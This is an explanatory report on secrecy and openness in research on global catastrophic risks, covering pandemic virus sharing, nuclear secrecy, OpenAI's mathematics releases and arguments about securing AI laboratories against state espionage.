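# Secrecy and openness in research on global catastrophic risks

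## What can be kept secret, and for what reasons

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do severe harm worldwide, up to human extinction. The usual examples are pandemics, large asteroid impacts, nuclear war and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists study these risks to prevent them, but some of what they learn could help someone cause a disaster. For example, knowing which mutations let a bird flu virus spread between mammals helps virologists recognize dangerous strains in wild birds, but it could also help someone build such a strain. Research whose results can serve both protection and attack is called dual-use research.

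Scientists, governments and companies disagree about what should happen to the results of research on global catastrophic risks, and about whether some of the work should be done at all. Science has a strong default of openness, which means making research available to anyone. Part of this default is communality, the norm that findings belong to the whole community, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "communism". Some governments favour restriction, meaning any limit on research or its spread, because they want to keep an advantage over rivals. Some scientists favour it because they worry about information hazards, the risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In practice, whoever holds a result has to decide which parts to keep secret and how strictly, although people often argue about secrecy as if it were all or nothing.

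### The ladder of restriction

| Restriction | Who ends up with the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing the work | Nobody | In January 2012 influenza researchers began a pause, which lasted a year, in experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals |
| Classifying it | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Designs of nuclear weapons |
| Omitting details | Everyone gets the finding, few get the means to repeat it | In 2013 the discoverers of what they took for a new botulinum toxin published without its gene sequence |
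| Limiting access | People whom a gatekeeper has approved | Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the only authorised stocks of live smallpox virus |
| Delaying publication | Everyone, later | OpenAI, the American AI company, released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019 |
| Publishing in full | Everyone, at once | NASA posts the orbits and impact odds of near-Earth asteroids online |

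Among these levels of secrecy, the biggest difference is between not doing the research and doing it but classifying the results. Staff can leak a classified result, spies can steal it, and a later government can use it. If nobody does the work, there is nothing to steal, but defenders also go without whatever they would have learned, and a pause binds only the people who agreed to it.

Secrecy is usually easier to relax than to restore. A journal can publish next year what it holds back today, but nobody can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. This gives cautious people a reason to start with more secrecy and relax it later. But the same reason applies to every doubtful case, so on its own it would justify holding back almost anything.

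Withholding a method conceals less than it seems to, because a competent reader who is told that something worked still learns that it is worth trying.

### Which part of the work to withhold

The owners of a research project can separately keep secret its idea, method, data and materials. The idea is the knowledge that something is possible. Part of the method is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from a paper. Data include gene sequences, and materials include virus samples. In AI, the closest equivalent to a sample is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. Unlike a virus sample, weights are a file, which a thief needs to copy only once.

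Other secrets concern the project as a whole. A government may hide that a programme exists, as the United States hid its atomic bomb project until August 1945. A laboratory may disclose that it has a programme but not what the programme can do. It may also withhold safety findings, or a warning that something is about to go wrong. Secrecy about safety findings and warnings is odd, because it often keeps the information from people who could have used it to protect themselves.

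The best-known attempt to classify what can be shared or kept secret in AI development is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. Bostrom described openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which can vary by degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the time could have been more open, for example by putting webcams in their meeting rooms or hiring out their staff to help other groups.

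He drew these distinctions because he expected the effects to differ. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed to him beneficial on almost any view, but he was more doubtful about openness about code and science, which might make a race between developers closer. He also allowed for exceptions by subject, such as the code for autonomous weapons. But he noted that basic AI research seldom divides so neatly, because it aims to find general methods that work across many tasks. A journal editor can hold back a paper on one dangerous virus and print the rest of the issue, but a general learning algorithm has no dangerous part to remove. This may be why AI companies so often publish a paper and keep the weights secret.

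OpenAI's mathematics releases in the autumn of 2026 show that a developer can disclose some aspects of its research while keeping others secret. The theorems threaten nobody, so the case illustrates these choices without the danger. On 21 September the company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training had begun on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which ones, and at that point the public had none of the results behind the claim.

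On 6 October OpenAI published the results: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 problems it had put to the model (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what came with them: versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs; ten summaries of the model's reasoning; statistics on the problems attempted; and estimates of the computing used, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not release the model, but said it was working to do so responsibly. It also withheld the model's name. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that it withheld the prompts too, citing Scientific American.

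Mathematicians had asked for more. A week earlier AGMAI, the independent advisory group that OpenAI was consulting, had published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 mathematicians and others answered its survey. For each result, it wanted laboratories to disclose the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wanted them to disclose how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve, because a list of successes means little without that number. AGMAI's first request was more drastic, asking the laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. That is the top rung of the ladder, and the mathematicians wanted it for the sake of openness, because they objected to results from a tool that the rest of their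 field could not use.

Publication quickly led to corrections. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but released the model's output for only two. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. The Lean code, about a million lines, had been published, but Mint noted in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the written proof was still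 missing.

An earlier case suggests that the code did not make the prose redundant. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Someone who has the code but not an explanation of it may know that a theorem holds but have little idea why.

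The five physicists released everything on 25 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended the hold by arguing that a computer can check a formal proof but not whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The first formal theorem that OpenAI offered had been slightly too weak, and the construction lacked proper credit to the earlier work on which it rested. The physicists still favoured a short, fixed hold in such cases, but gave up their own because they thought a group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it.

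*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a sharp reply on a Columbia University mathematics site, complained that OpenAI's claims had circulated for a month while nobody outside could challenge them. The complaint is fair, but it is an objection to announcing a result loudly while hiding the proof. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the result until the committee finished, the delay would have misled no one.

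### Three motives

*Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005) lists several ordinary reasons for restricting research: to protect priority, credit and intellectual property, the privacy of study participants, and national or international security. When a catastrophe is at stake, three motives matter most, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who the holder is keeping the secret from.

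One reason for secrecy is advantage over rivals: the holder keeps information from competitors but uses it freely itself. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) lists military AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, and space as three priority areas for battlefield dominance, and includes a commitment to protect American research from foreign theft. This kind of national advantage is a gain relative to other states, and may or may not make anyone safer in absolute terms. Companies have the same motive to keep secrets from other companies.

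Another reason for secrecy is to protect everyone. People with this motive want to keep the information from anyone who might misuse or mishandle it, including allies, and would be glad if rivals kept it secret too. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on H5N1 strains that could pass through the air between ferrets. These were gain-of-function experiments, which give a biological agent new or stronger properties. The board worried about terrorists and accidents anywhere in the world. It changed its mind the following March, and both papers came out in full later that year.

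The third reason is to avoid public alarm, which leads experts and officials to keep what they know from the public. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might strike the Earth in 2028. Within about a day, older photographs had helped to rule out the impact. The International Astronomical Union then set up a voluntary review, in which specialists check such predictions, normally within 72 hours, before the discoverers announce them. A three-day check against false alarms is easy to defend, but withholding a sound warning to keep people calm is harder to defend because it takes away their chance to prepare.

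Any degree of secrecy can have more than one motive, and so can a decision not to do the research at all. Such a decision may be meant to protect everyone, but it can also serve national interests. The White House recommends mutual restraint in some areas partly because it can deny competitors an advantage and save American money for other things, and it cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons. A company that withholds a powerful model may fear both misuse and its competitors, and outsiders have a hard time telling which fear decided the matter.

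### The legal baseline in the United States

American law has two opposite defaults. President Reagan set the general one, openness, in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary work and industrial development. The products of such research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, the government is to classify it. Agencies may impose no other restriction unless a statute provides for one, so they cannot create their own category of unclassified work that researchers must keep to themselves.

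It is hard to establish whether the directive still stands. Such directives normally stay in force until a later president rescinds or replaces them, and in 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that this one remained policy. In a strategy from August 2026, the White House wrote that the country's research enterprise "remains open", but it was describing the state of research, not confirming a legal rule. The strategy also calls for new limits: no funding of fundamental research for high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, and automated security vetting of proposals. Congress has added limits too. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon funding to universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign entities, and the act for 2026 extends the requirements on such collaboration.

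These measures govern who may take part in research and who receives funding, but leave researchers free to publish their findings. The directive also allows for exceptions set by statute, so the measures can coexist with it. The directive is probably still in force in 2026, though this has not been proven.

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, without any decision to classify it, and remains so until an official decides to release it. The government interprets the law as covering ideas that private citizens work out for themselves,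 but the courts have never settled whether it does.

Nothing comparable exists for pathogens or AI as such. A university virologist with a federal grant can share results openly unless the government classifies the project or a particular statute applies. The directive covers federally funded work, so it does not apply to a company that pays for its own AI research.

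## The case for openness

The American default of openness comes largely from an older belief that science gets things right more often when outsiders can check the work. Other defenders of openness emphasize the benefits of sharing knowledge that protects people, and a few claim that open countries end up stronger than secretive ones.

### How open science catches mistakes

The classic account of scientific openness is Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists feel bound by, partly because the norms work and partly because scientists believe they are right.

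Universalism means judging a claim by criteria fixed in advance, regardless of who makes it. This lets scientists reject a famous author's mistakes and use an outsider's discoveries. Merton gives the example of John Graunt, a London tradesman who studied death records. When the Royal Society was reluctant to admit him, Charles II told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found.

Organized scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in, and exempting no belief from scrutiny. Merton attributed disinterestedness to the fact that rivals check one another's results, so cheating is seldom worthwhile. He did not claim that scientists are unusually honest people.

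All of this depends on communality. Nobody can apply impersonal criteria to a claim whose data are hidden, and sceptics cannot test a method that its inventor keeps secret. Merton therefore called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Under communality, discoverers give up ownership of their findings in return for recognition, which they can earn only by publishing.

The sociologist Robert Merton saw that secrecy can do harm even when nobody intends it. The eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish discovered what is now called Coulomb's law of electric force more than a decade before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, but left the work unpublished. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published it in 1879, physicists no longer needed it. Merton thought Cavendish's modesty was "seriously misplaced".

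Open publication helps catch mistakes because it lets many strangers check the work. Suppose, for illustration, that any one competent reader has a 2% chance of noticing a mistake in a paper. If readers work independently, ten reviewers have about an 18% chance of catching it, and 200 readers about a 98% chance. The real gain is smaller because readers share blind spots. But colleagues on a secret project probably share more of them than strangers do, and the project's managers have to guess in advance who might spot the problem. Economists have measured some of what research loses when outsiders cannot get data or materials.

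Scientists do not always live by these norms. Ian Mitroff studied 42 prominent scientists over three and a half years while they worked on the lunar rocks. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he argued that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm that scientists also respect. They judge work partly by who did it, which saves time. They admire colleagues who cling to a theory, because a new idea may need a stubborn advocate to survive early criticism. And they think a researcher is entitled to keep a discovery secret for a while, to check it before others see it or claim it.

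Merton's norms are at best a partial description of how scientists behave. He inferred them from what scientists wrote and from their indignation when someone broke the rules, not from a survey. According to *Merton's `Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007), he was also arguing against political opponents, including those with a left-wing view of science as a model for society, and he portrayed science as a field that already policed itself intensely.

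Whether secrecy prevents criticism or only delays it depends on the institution. A moon scientist who hid a result still had to publish it eventually to get any credit, and then everyone else could criticize it. A classified laboratory removes that pressure to publish, because its staff can earn promotion for work that no outsider will ever see. Mitroff's findings are therefore a good reason to tolerate a few months of secrecy, but they do little to justify permanent secrecy.

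### Knowledge that sharing does not use up

Merton's argument applies to all knowledge, whether or not it is useful. Another reason to share knowledge that protects people is that sharing does not use it up, which economists call being non-rival. A dose of vaccine can be given only once, but factories in many countries can use the same recipe. Similarly, every country can use the same orbit calculations to learn whether an asteroid is a threat.

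The Danish physicist Niels Bohr turned this shared interest into a political proposal. He had advised the scientists building the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the weapon before anyone used it. They refused, and that September they agreed to have him investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians.

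In June 1950 Bohr took his case to the United Nations in an open letter. He called for an open world, in which people and information would cross borders freely and each country could see what the others were doing. He reasoned that nuclear weapons endangered every country, and that no government would trust an agreement to control them unless it could look inside its rivals' laboratories and factories. Secrecy, he argued, would therefore keep everyone arming. In this argument, openness spreads knowledge and also gives rivals a reason to trust one another. Bohr wanted it to be mutual, and was not asking one country to publish its bomb designs on its own.

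The Korean War began about two weeks later, and nothing came of the letter. Governments eventually accepted a small part of the idea. From 1988, under a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Bohr was right that bitter rivals can open themselves to inspection, but they did so only after nearly four decades, when a Soviet leader wanted a deal.

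### When a rival also gains

Those who share non-rival knowledge still have all of it, but they may dislike the result. A government, for example, may worry that a better-protected rival state will behave more aggressively, or may want to stay ahead.

Suppose a state has developed a defence that would be worth 100 to its rival, and the state counts each unit the rival gains as a loss of w units of its own. Let b be what the state gains when the rival is protected. With a contagious disease, b can be large, because a vaccinated neighbour sends fewer infections across the border. The state is better off sharing the defence if b is greater than 100w.

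With b = 30, the holder benefits from sharing at w = 0.2, because it gains 30 and feels a loss of only 20. At w = 0.4 the loss is 40, so the holder does better not to share. The gain and loss are equal at w = 0.3. A government can therefore have reason to share a vaccine with an enemy without being generous, as long as it does not resent the enemy's gains too much. For a defence against something that does not spread, such as a missile, b may be close to zero, and then even mild rivalry is enough to prevent sharing.

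Reciprocity changes this considerably. Suppose the rival has an equally good defence against another disease, worth 100 to the holder, and also gains 30 when the holder is protected. The holder's payoffs are then as follows.

| Who shares | Holder's payoff | At w = 0.2 | At w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the holder | 30 − 100w | 10 | −10 |
| Only the rival | 100 − 30w | 94 | 88 |
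| Both | 130 − 130w | 104 | 78 |

A swap now beats mutual secrecy whenever w is below 1, meaning that the holder dislikes the rival's gains less than it likes its own. But at w = 0.4, each side would do even better by taking the other's defence and keeping its own secret (88 instead of 78). If both states reason that way, neither shares and both get nothing.

The two states can escape this trap if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a state that cheats once never receives anything again. At w = 0.4, a cheat gains 10 today and loses 78 in every later exchange, so honesty is the better choice if the chance of another exchange is more than about 11%. The threat works only if each state can tell whether the other is holding something back, which Bohr's mutual access would help them do.

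A promise to share is also unconvincing when it contradicts how the parties otherwise treat each other. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

### Whether open societies end up stronger

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, thought that secrecy does considerable harm to the state that practises it, which this report has not yet considered. In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, he argued that even a state that cares only about beating its rivals should be open in the long run. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

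Kantrowitz started with technical disputes. When engineers on an open project disagree, either side can appeal to outside experts, and the better argument has a fair chance of winning. Engineers on a secret project have no one to appeal to, so managers tend to settle disputes by rank and by what would embarrass them least. This may do little damage to a routine upgrade but more to an ambitious project, which is likely to take several wrong turns that someone has to admit.

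He also expected secrecy to lead to corruption. Officials whose work nobody can inspect have less reason to avoid waste, delay and favouritism. They carry these habits into the next secret project, and the people best placed to notice the decline benefit from it. On this account, secrecy brings early benefits but does more harm every year.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample to the case for openness, because it was highly secret and built an atomic bomb in about three years. Kantrowitz replied that when an open society turns secretive in an emergency, its scientists still have open habits, and the danger keeps them honest for a while. He accepted that secrecy can be an excellent short-term weapon, but he expected its benefits to run out if it outlasted the emergency.

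In the sharing example, Kantrowitz's argument adds a term, s, for the harm that secrecy does to the holder, so openness is better for the holder when b + s is greater than 100w. With b = 30 and w = 0.4, any s above 10 is enough. Openness differs slightly from sharing with a rival, since a state can send a rival one vaccine and keep everything else secret. But if Kantrowitz is right that s grows with time, even a very hostile state should eventually prefer openness.

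He offered little evidence that it does. His essay contains few examples, and private companies are a difficult case for his argument, since many develop their products in secret and do very well. But they eventually have to sell those products, which exposes them to a test that a secret weapons programme can avoid for decades.

In reply, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on biosecurity, agreed that secrecy makes organisations less well informed and more prone to corruption, but he doubted that the damage keeps getting worse. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the United States, and most defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and Lewis saw no dramatic decline in them between the 1950s and the 1980s. The agency probably also knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. If the harm from secrecy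 is steady, a state can weigh it against the benefits and may reasonably decide to accept it indefinitely.

Lewis recognised that larger budgets could have hidden a decline, but he seems right that anyone who claims the damage from secrecy grows has to show it. Kantrowitz persuasively described real harms, but he did not establish that they always outweigh the benefits of secrecy in the end.

Lewis instead proposed disclosing information in whatever way most helps good actors relative to bad ones. Often this means telling everyone, because there may be no bad actors, or they may be unable to use the information, or they may already know it, in which case publication only helps defenders catch up. But he would use a trusted channel that reaches only the defenders when one exists.

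Under his rule, most of the case for openness still holds for knowledge that protects people and does not help anyone attack. The rule does not support openness about everything, and it depends on someone correctly identifying the good actors. Publishing openly has the underrated advantage of not requiring that judgement.

### Openness on one side only

Bohr's mutual access and the swap in the sharing example both need a partner who shares in return, but some actors will take what others publish and give nothing back. In *Beyond the Beacon*, the astronomer Garrett (2026) describes openness as a norm that binds only those who choose to observe it.

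He led the group that in 2026 updated the declaration of principles for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The declaration encourages scientists who confirm a signal to preserve and share their data, methods and code. Sharing has little downside if the signal shows only that extraterrestrial intelligence exists. But a signal might contain usable knowledge about energy, materials or computing, and states could then try to decode it in secret. So could large companies, none of which has signed the declaration and some of which already have the computers, the AI and even the receiving stations.

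Garrett still wants astronomers to publish. He does not expect everyone to be open, but hopes people will keep judging secret or self-interested claims against the open record. Some evidence suggests that openness would bring in capable helpers. When a project called A Sign in Space released a simulated alien message, a community of thousands extracted the signal within days, although the image inside it took another year to decode.

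Openness works well against false claims. A company that announced a fake decoding would struggle to persuade anyone while the data were public. Openness works less well when the secret work is sound and its owner wants to use it, because a firm that has learned to make a better battery does not need astronomers to believe it. Scientists who publish openly then have to accept that some of their readers will contribute nothing in return. This is usually tolerable if the knowledge mainly protects people, since a free rider who builds a vaccine factory still helps to stop the disease.

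### Free samples and unaffordable vaccines

Openness can also be unfair to those who practise it. By early 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than almost any other country, and it had been sending virus samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The government stopped sending them after it learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It objected that companies would turn freely given viruses into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford, and that rich countries would get them first.

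Withholding the samples was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because virologists need recent viruses to see whether a strain is adapting to humans and to keep vaccines up to date. But the complaint was sound. Although sharing knowledge of a virus doesn't use it up, vaccine doses are limited, and when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already ordered most of what manufacturers could make.

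The usual remedy is benefit-sharing, in which countries share their pathogens quickly and in return get a guaranteed part of what companies make from them. WHO's members adopted such a scheme for pandemic influenza in 2011. A manufacturer that receives samples through WHO's laboratories signs a contract and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output.

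Those contracts are tied to physical samples, and companies increasingly work without samples. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists posted the virus's genetic sequence online. This is a strong example of the benefits of openness, but anyone who downloads a sequence from an open database can start work without making any commitments.

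WHO's members are negotiating rules for both samples and sequences. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for later. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, describes two camps. The African countries and a wider alliance of developing countries, the Group for Equity, want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before getting access. Under the African proposal, regional centres would keep control of the data. These countries also want companies to pay subscriptions, transfer technology and license their pandemic products to other makers. The European Union prefers open databases and several routes to access, and its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the other side's approach "transactional".

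When talks resumed in September 2026, Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said that voluntary contributions and goodwill could not replace a binding link between access and benefits.

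A contract that a company must sign before it sees the data is a restriction, even if its purpose is to keep countries sharing. It could also cause delays in the first weeks of an outbreak, when time matters most. But the developing countries have a strong practical argument for it, because once a sequence is public they have nothing left to bargain with, and after 2009 and COVID-19 they have little reason to rely on promises. It would probably be best for manufacturers to sign well before any outbreak, so that they could get the data as soon as one began. Standard contracts could make this possible, but companies could avoid signing them by using open, anonymous databases.

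The annex is still unfinished. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, gave them up to another year. In September, a note in the draft left the exclusion of influenza viruses for further consultation, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Viruses like the ones Indonesia withheld could therefore stay under the 2011 scheme.

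A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The co-chairs reported real progress on both access and benefits, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds between January and March. Countries cannot start ratifying the main agreement until they settle the annex. Until then, manufacturers are not bound by its central provision, which is to donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost.

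## The case for secrecy for national advantage

A government may want to keep some research inside the country, because a discovery is most valuable to it while its rivals don't have it. By contrast, the governments negotiating over pandemic viruses all want samples and sequences to cross borders, though they disagree about the terms of sharing.

Codebreaking is the clearest example. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. If they had published their methods, German forces would have changed their ciphers, and the British would have lost most of what they had gained. Even Kantrowitz accepted short-term secrecy of this kind. People disagree about how far this reasoning extends, particularly whether it covers advanced AI.

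### The five premises

A government that keeps knowledge secret for national advantage relies on five claims. Each claim supports a different part of its case, and that part fails if the claim is false.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The knowledge gives a large advantage | The state has no national reason to hide it |
| The state can keep it long enough to matter | The state pays for secrecy and loses the advantage anyway, so it would do better to work faster or to guard something physical |
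| Rivals would use it worse | The state may still want to be ahead, but nobody else has a reason to want that |
| Being ahead makes the nation, or the world, safer | Secrecy may bring wealth or prestige, but the state cannot justify it as protection |
| The gain exceeds the loss from closed exchange | Even a selfish state does better to publish |

The British codebreakers could have defended all five. They learned where German submarines were, and Germany did not find out until after the war that its codes had been broken. Most of the world had good reason to prefer a British victory. Outside mathematicians would have had to contribute a great deal to make up for losing the source.

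American nuclear policy just after the war was harder to defend. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Probably few people in Washington thought Britain would use the bomb more recklessly than the United States, so the case for excluding it rested mostly on national advantage. The policy did not preserve that advantage for long, because Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

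### Locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known modern version of the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He believed that American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental task, within a few years. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after and to decide any military contest. But he complained that the companies were guarding their work only about as well as an ordinary start-up does.

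He wanted to protect two things. One was the weights, since a thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying for the research or the computers. He thought the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have done China little good, but that the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself would let a country far behind begin improving its own systems at once.

The other was what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical insights that let a developer get better results from the same computing power. These needed protection years earlier, he argued, because laboratories were already working out the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate, a developer with a two-year lead needs a tenth of the computing power for the same result. By his estimate, American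 export controls had made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, so leaking one year of algorithmic progress would cancel their effect.

Aschenbrenner thought that companies could keep such secrets. Trading firms do, even though an employee could reveal the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. But to protect secrets from a determined state, he wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers with security clearances working in rooms built for classified material, and a rule that no one could run code without a colleague's approval. He doubted that companies could do this without the government. A security expert had told him that China could probably steal a model's weights even from a company that did everything it could to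 protect them.

He predicted in 2024 that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, but theft may not be the main reason. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published both its weights and how it was trained.

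American legislators have another explanation. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Select Committee announced the report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A developer can extract capabilities without spying or stealing files, by collecting a rival model's answers and training its own model on them. If the committees are right, Aschenbrenner's measures would leave a large gap, because a company that keeps its weights and methods secret still has to give customers its model's answers.

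### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. They reasoned that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power in its favour. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that history supported this, in remarks quoted under the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*.

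Despite the name, the recommendation does not mention secrecy. The Commission asked for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders priority over others. The recommendation therefore supported the claim that AGI would bring a large advantage, but left open whether anyone could keep AGI secret or use it safely. The Commission reported that the United States already led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. It worried that China was catching up quickly, but did not show that only a crash programme could prevent China from doing so.

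*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers, special forces operators and data-centre builders, about how a national project could succeed or fail. The report concluded that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

The Commission has since turned to other tools. In 2025 its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its next report, published on 18 November 2026, made 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). In it, the Commission credited America's remaining lead in computing power mainly to export controls on chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

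Export controls on chips are an important alternative to secrecy. Chips are objects that customs officers can count, so a government can deny them to a rival while letting researchers publish what they like. Chinese companies have got around these controls by using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. Although a government cannot take back an idea once it has spread, it can close a gap in chip controls when it finds one, as the Commerce Department tried to do with a new rule.

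### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner also offered a reason for secrecy that people outside the United States could share. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States pause for six months near the end of the race, while researchers made sure that superintelligent systems would do what their makers intended. It could also use the systems to develop defences against new weapons, and officials would have time to think. If the lead were only a month or two, China would move ahead during a six-month pause, so nobody would dare to pause.

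The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave because the original reason for the work had gone.

A national lead may also be of no use to a company deciding whether to pause. Suppose the best American laboratory is 18 months ahead of China but only two months ahead of an American competitor. It can pause for two months before it loses its lead. To use the other 16 months, the American laboratories would have to agree to slow down together or the government would have to make them, and keeping secrets from China does not help with either.

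Some people object that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner replied that progressing at 90% of full speed is clearly better than going at full speed and having everything stolen immediately. That is true, but he assumes a small slowdown and total theft.

A made-up example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose American laboratories make one unit of progress a year at full speed, Chinese laboratories would make half a unit by themselves, and Chinese spies steal some share of the difference.

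| American security | American progress per year | Share of the difference stolen | Yearly growth of the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Weak | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Strict | 0.9 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Strict | 0.9 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Extreme | 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

If China would otherwise steal everything, even extreme security is worth having. If it would steal only half, security that slows the United States by 10% is still worthwhile, provided that it keeps theft below about 38%. But security that slows the United States by 30% would leave it with a smaller lead than weak security would, even if every theft were stopped.

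Aschenbrenner gave the 10% figure only as an illustration, and the precautions he wanted against state spies go well beyond those of an ordinary company. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to keep out state spies would slow research a lot, including safety research. The promised extra time, such as a six-month pause, is worth less if safety researchers cannot easily run code or talk to colleagues.

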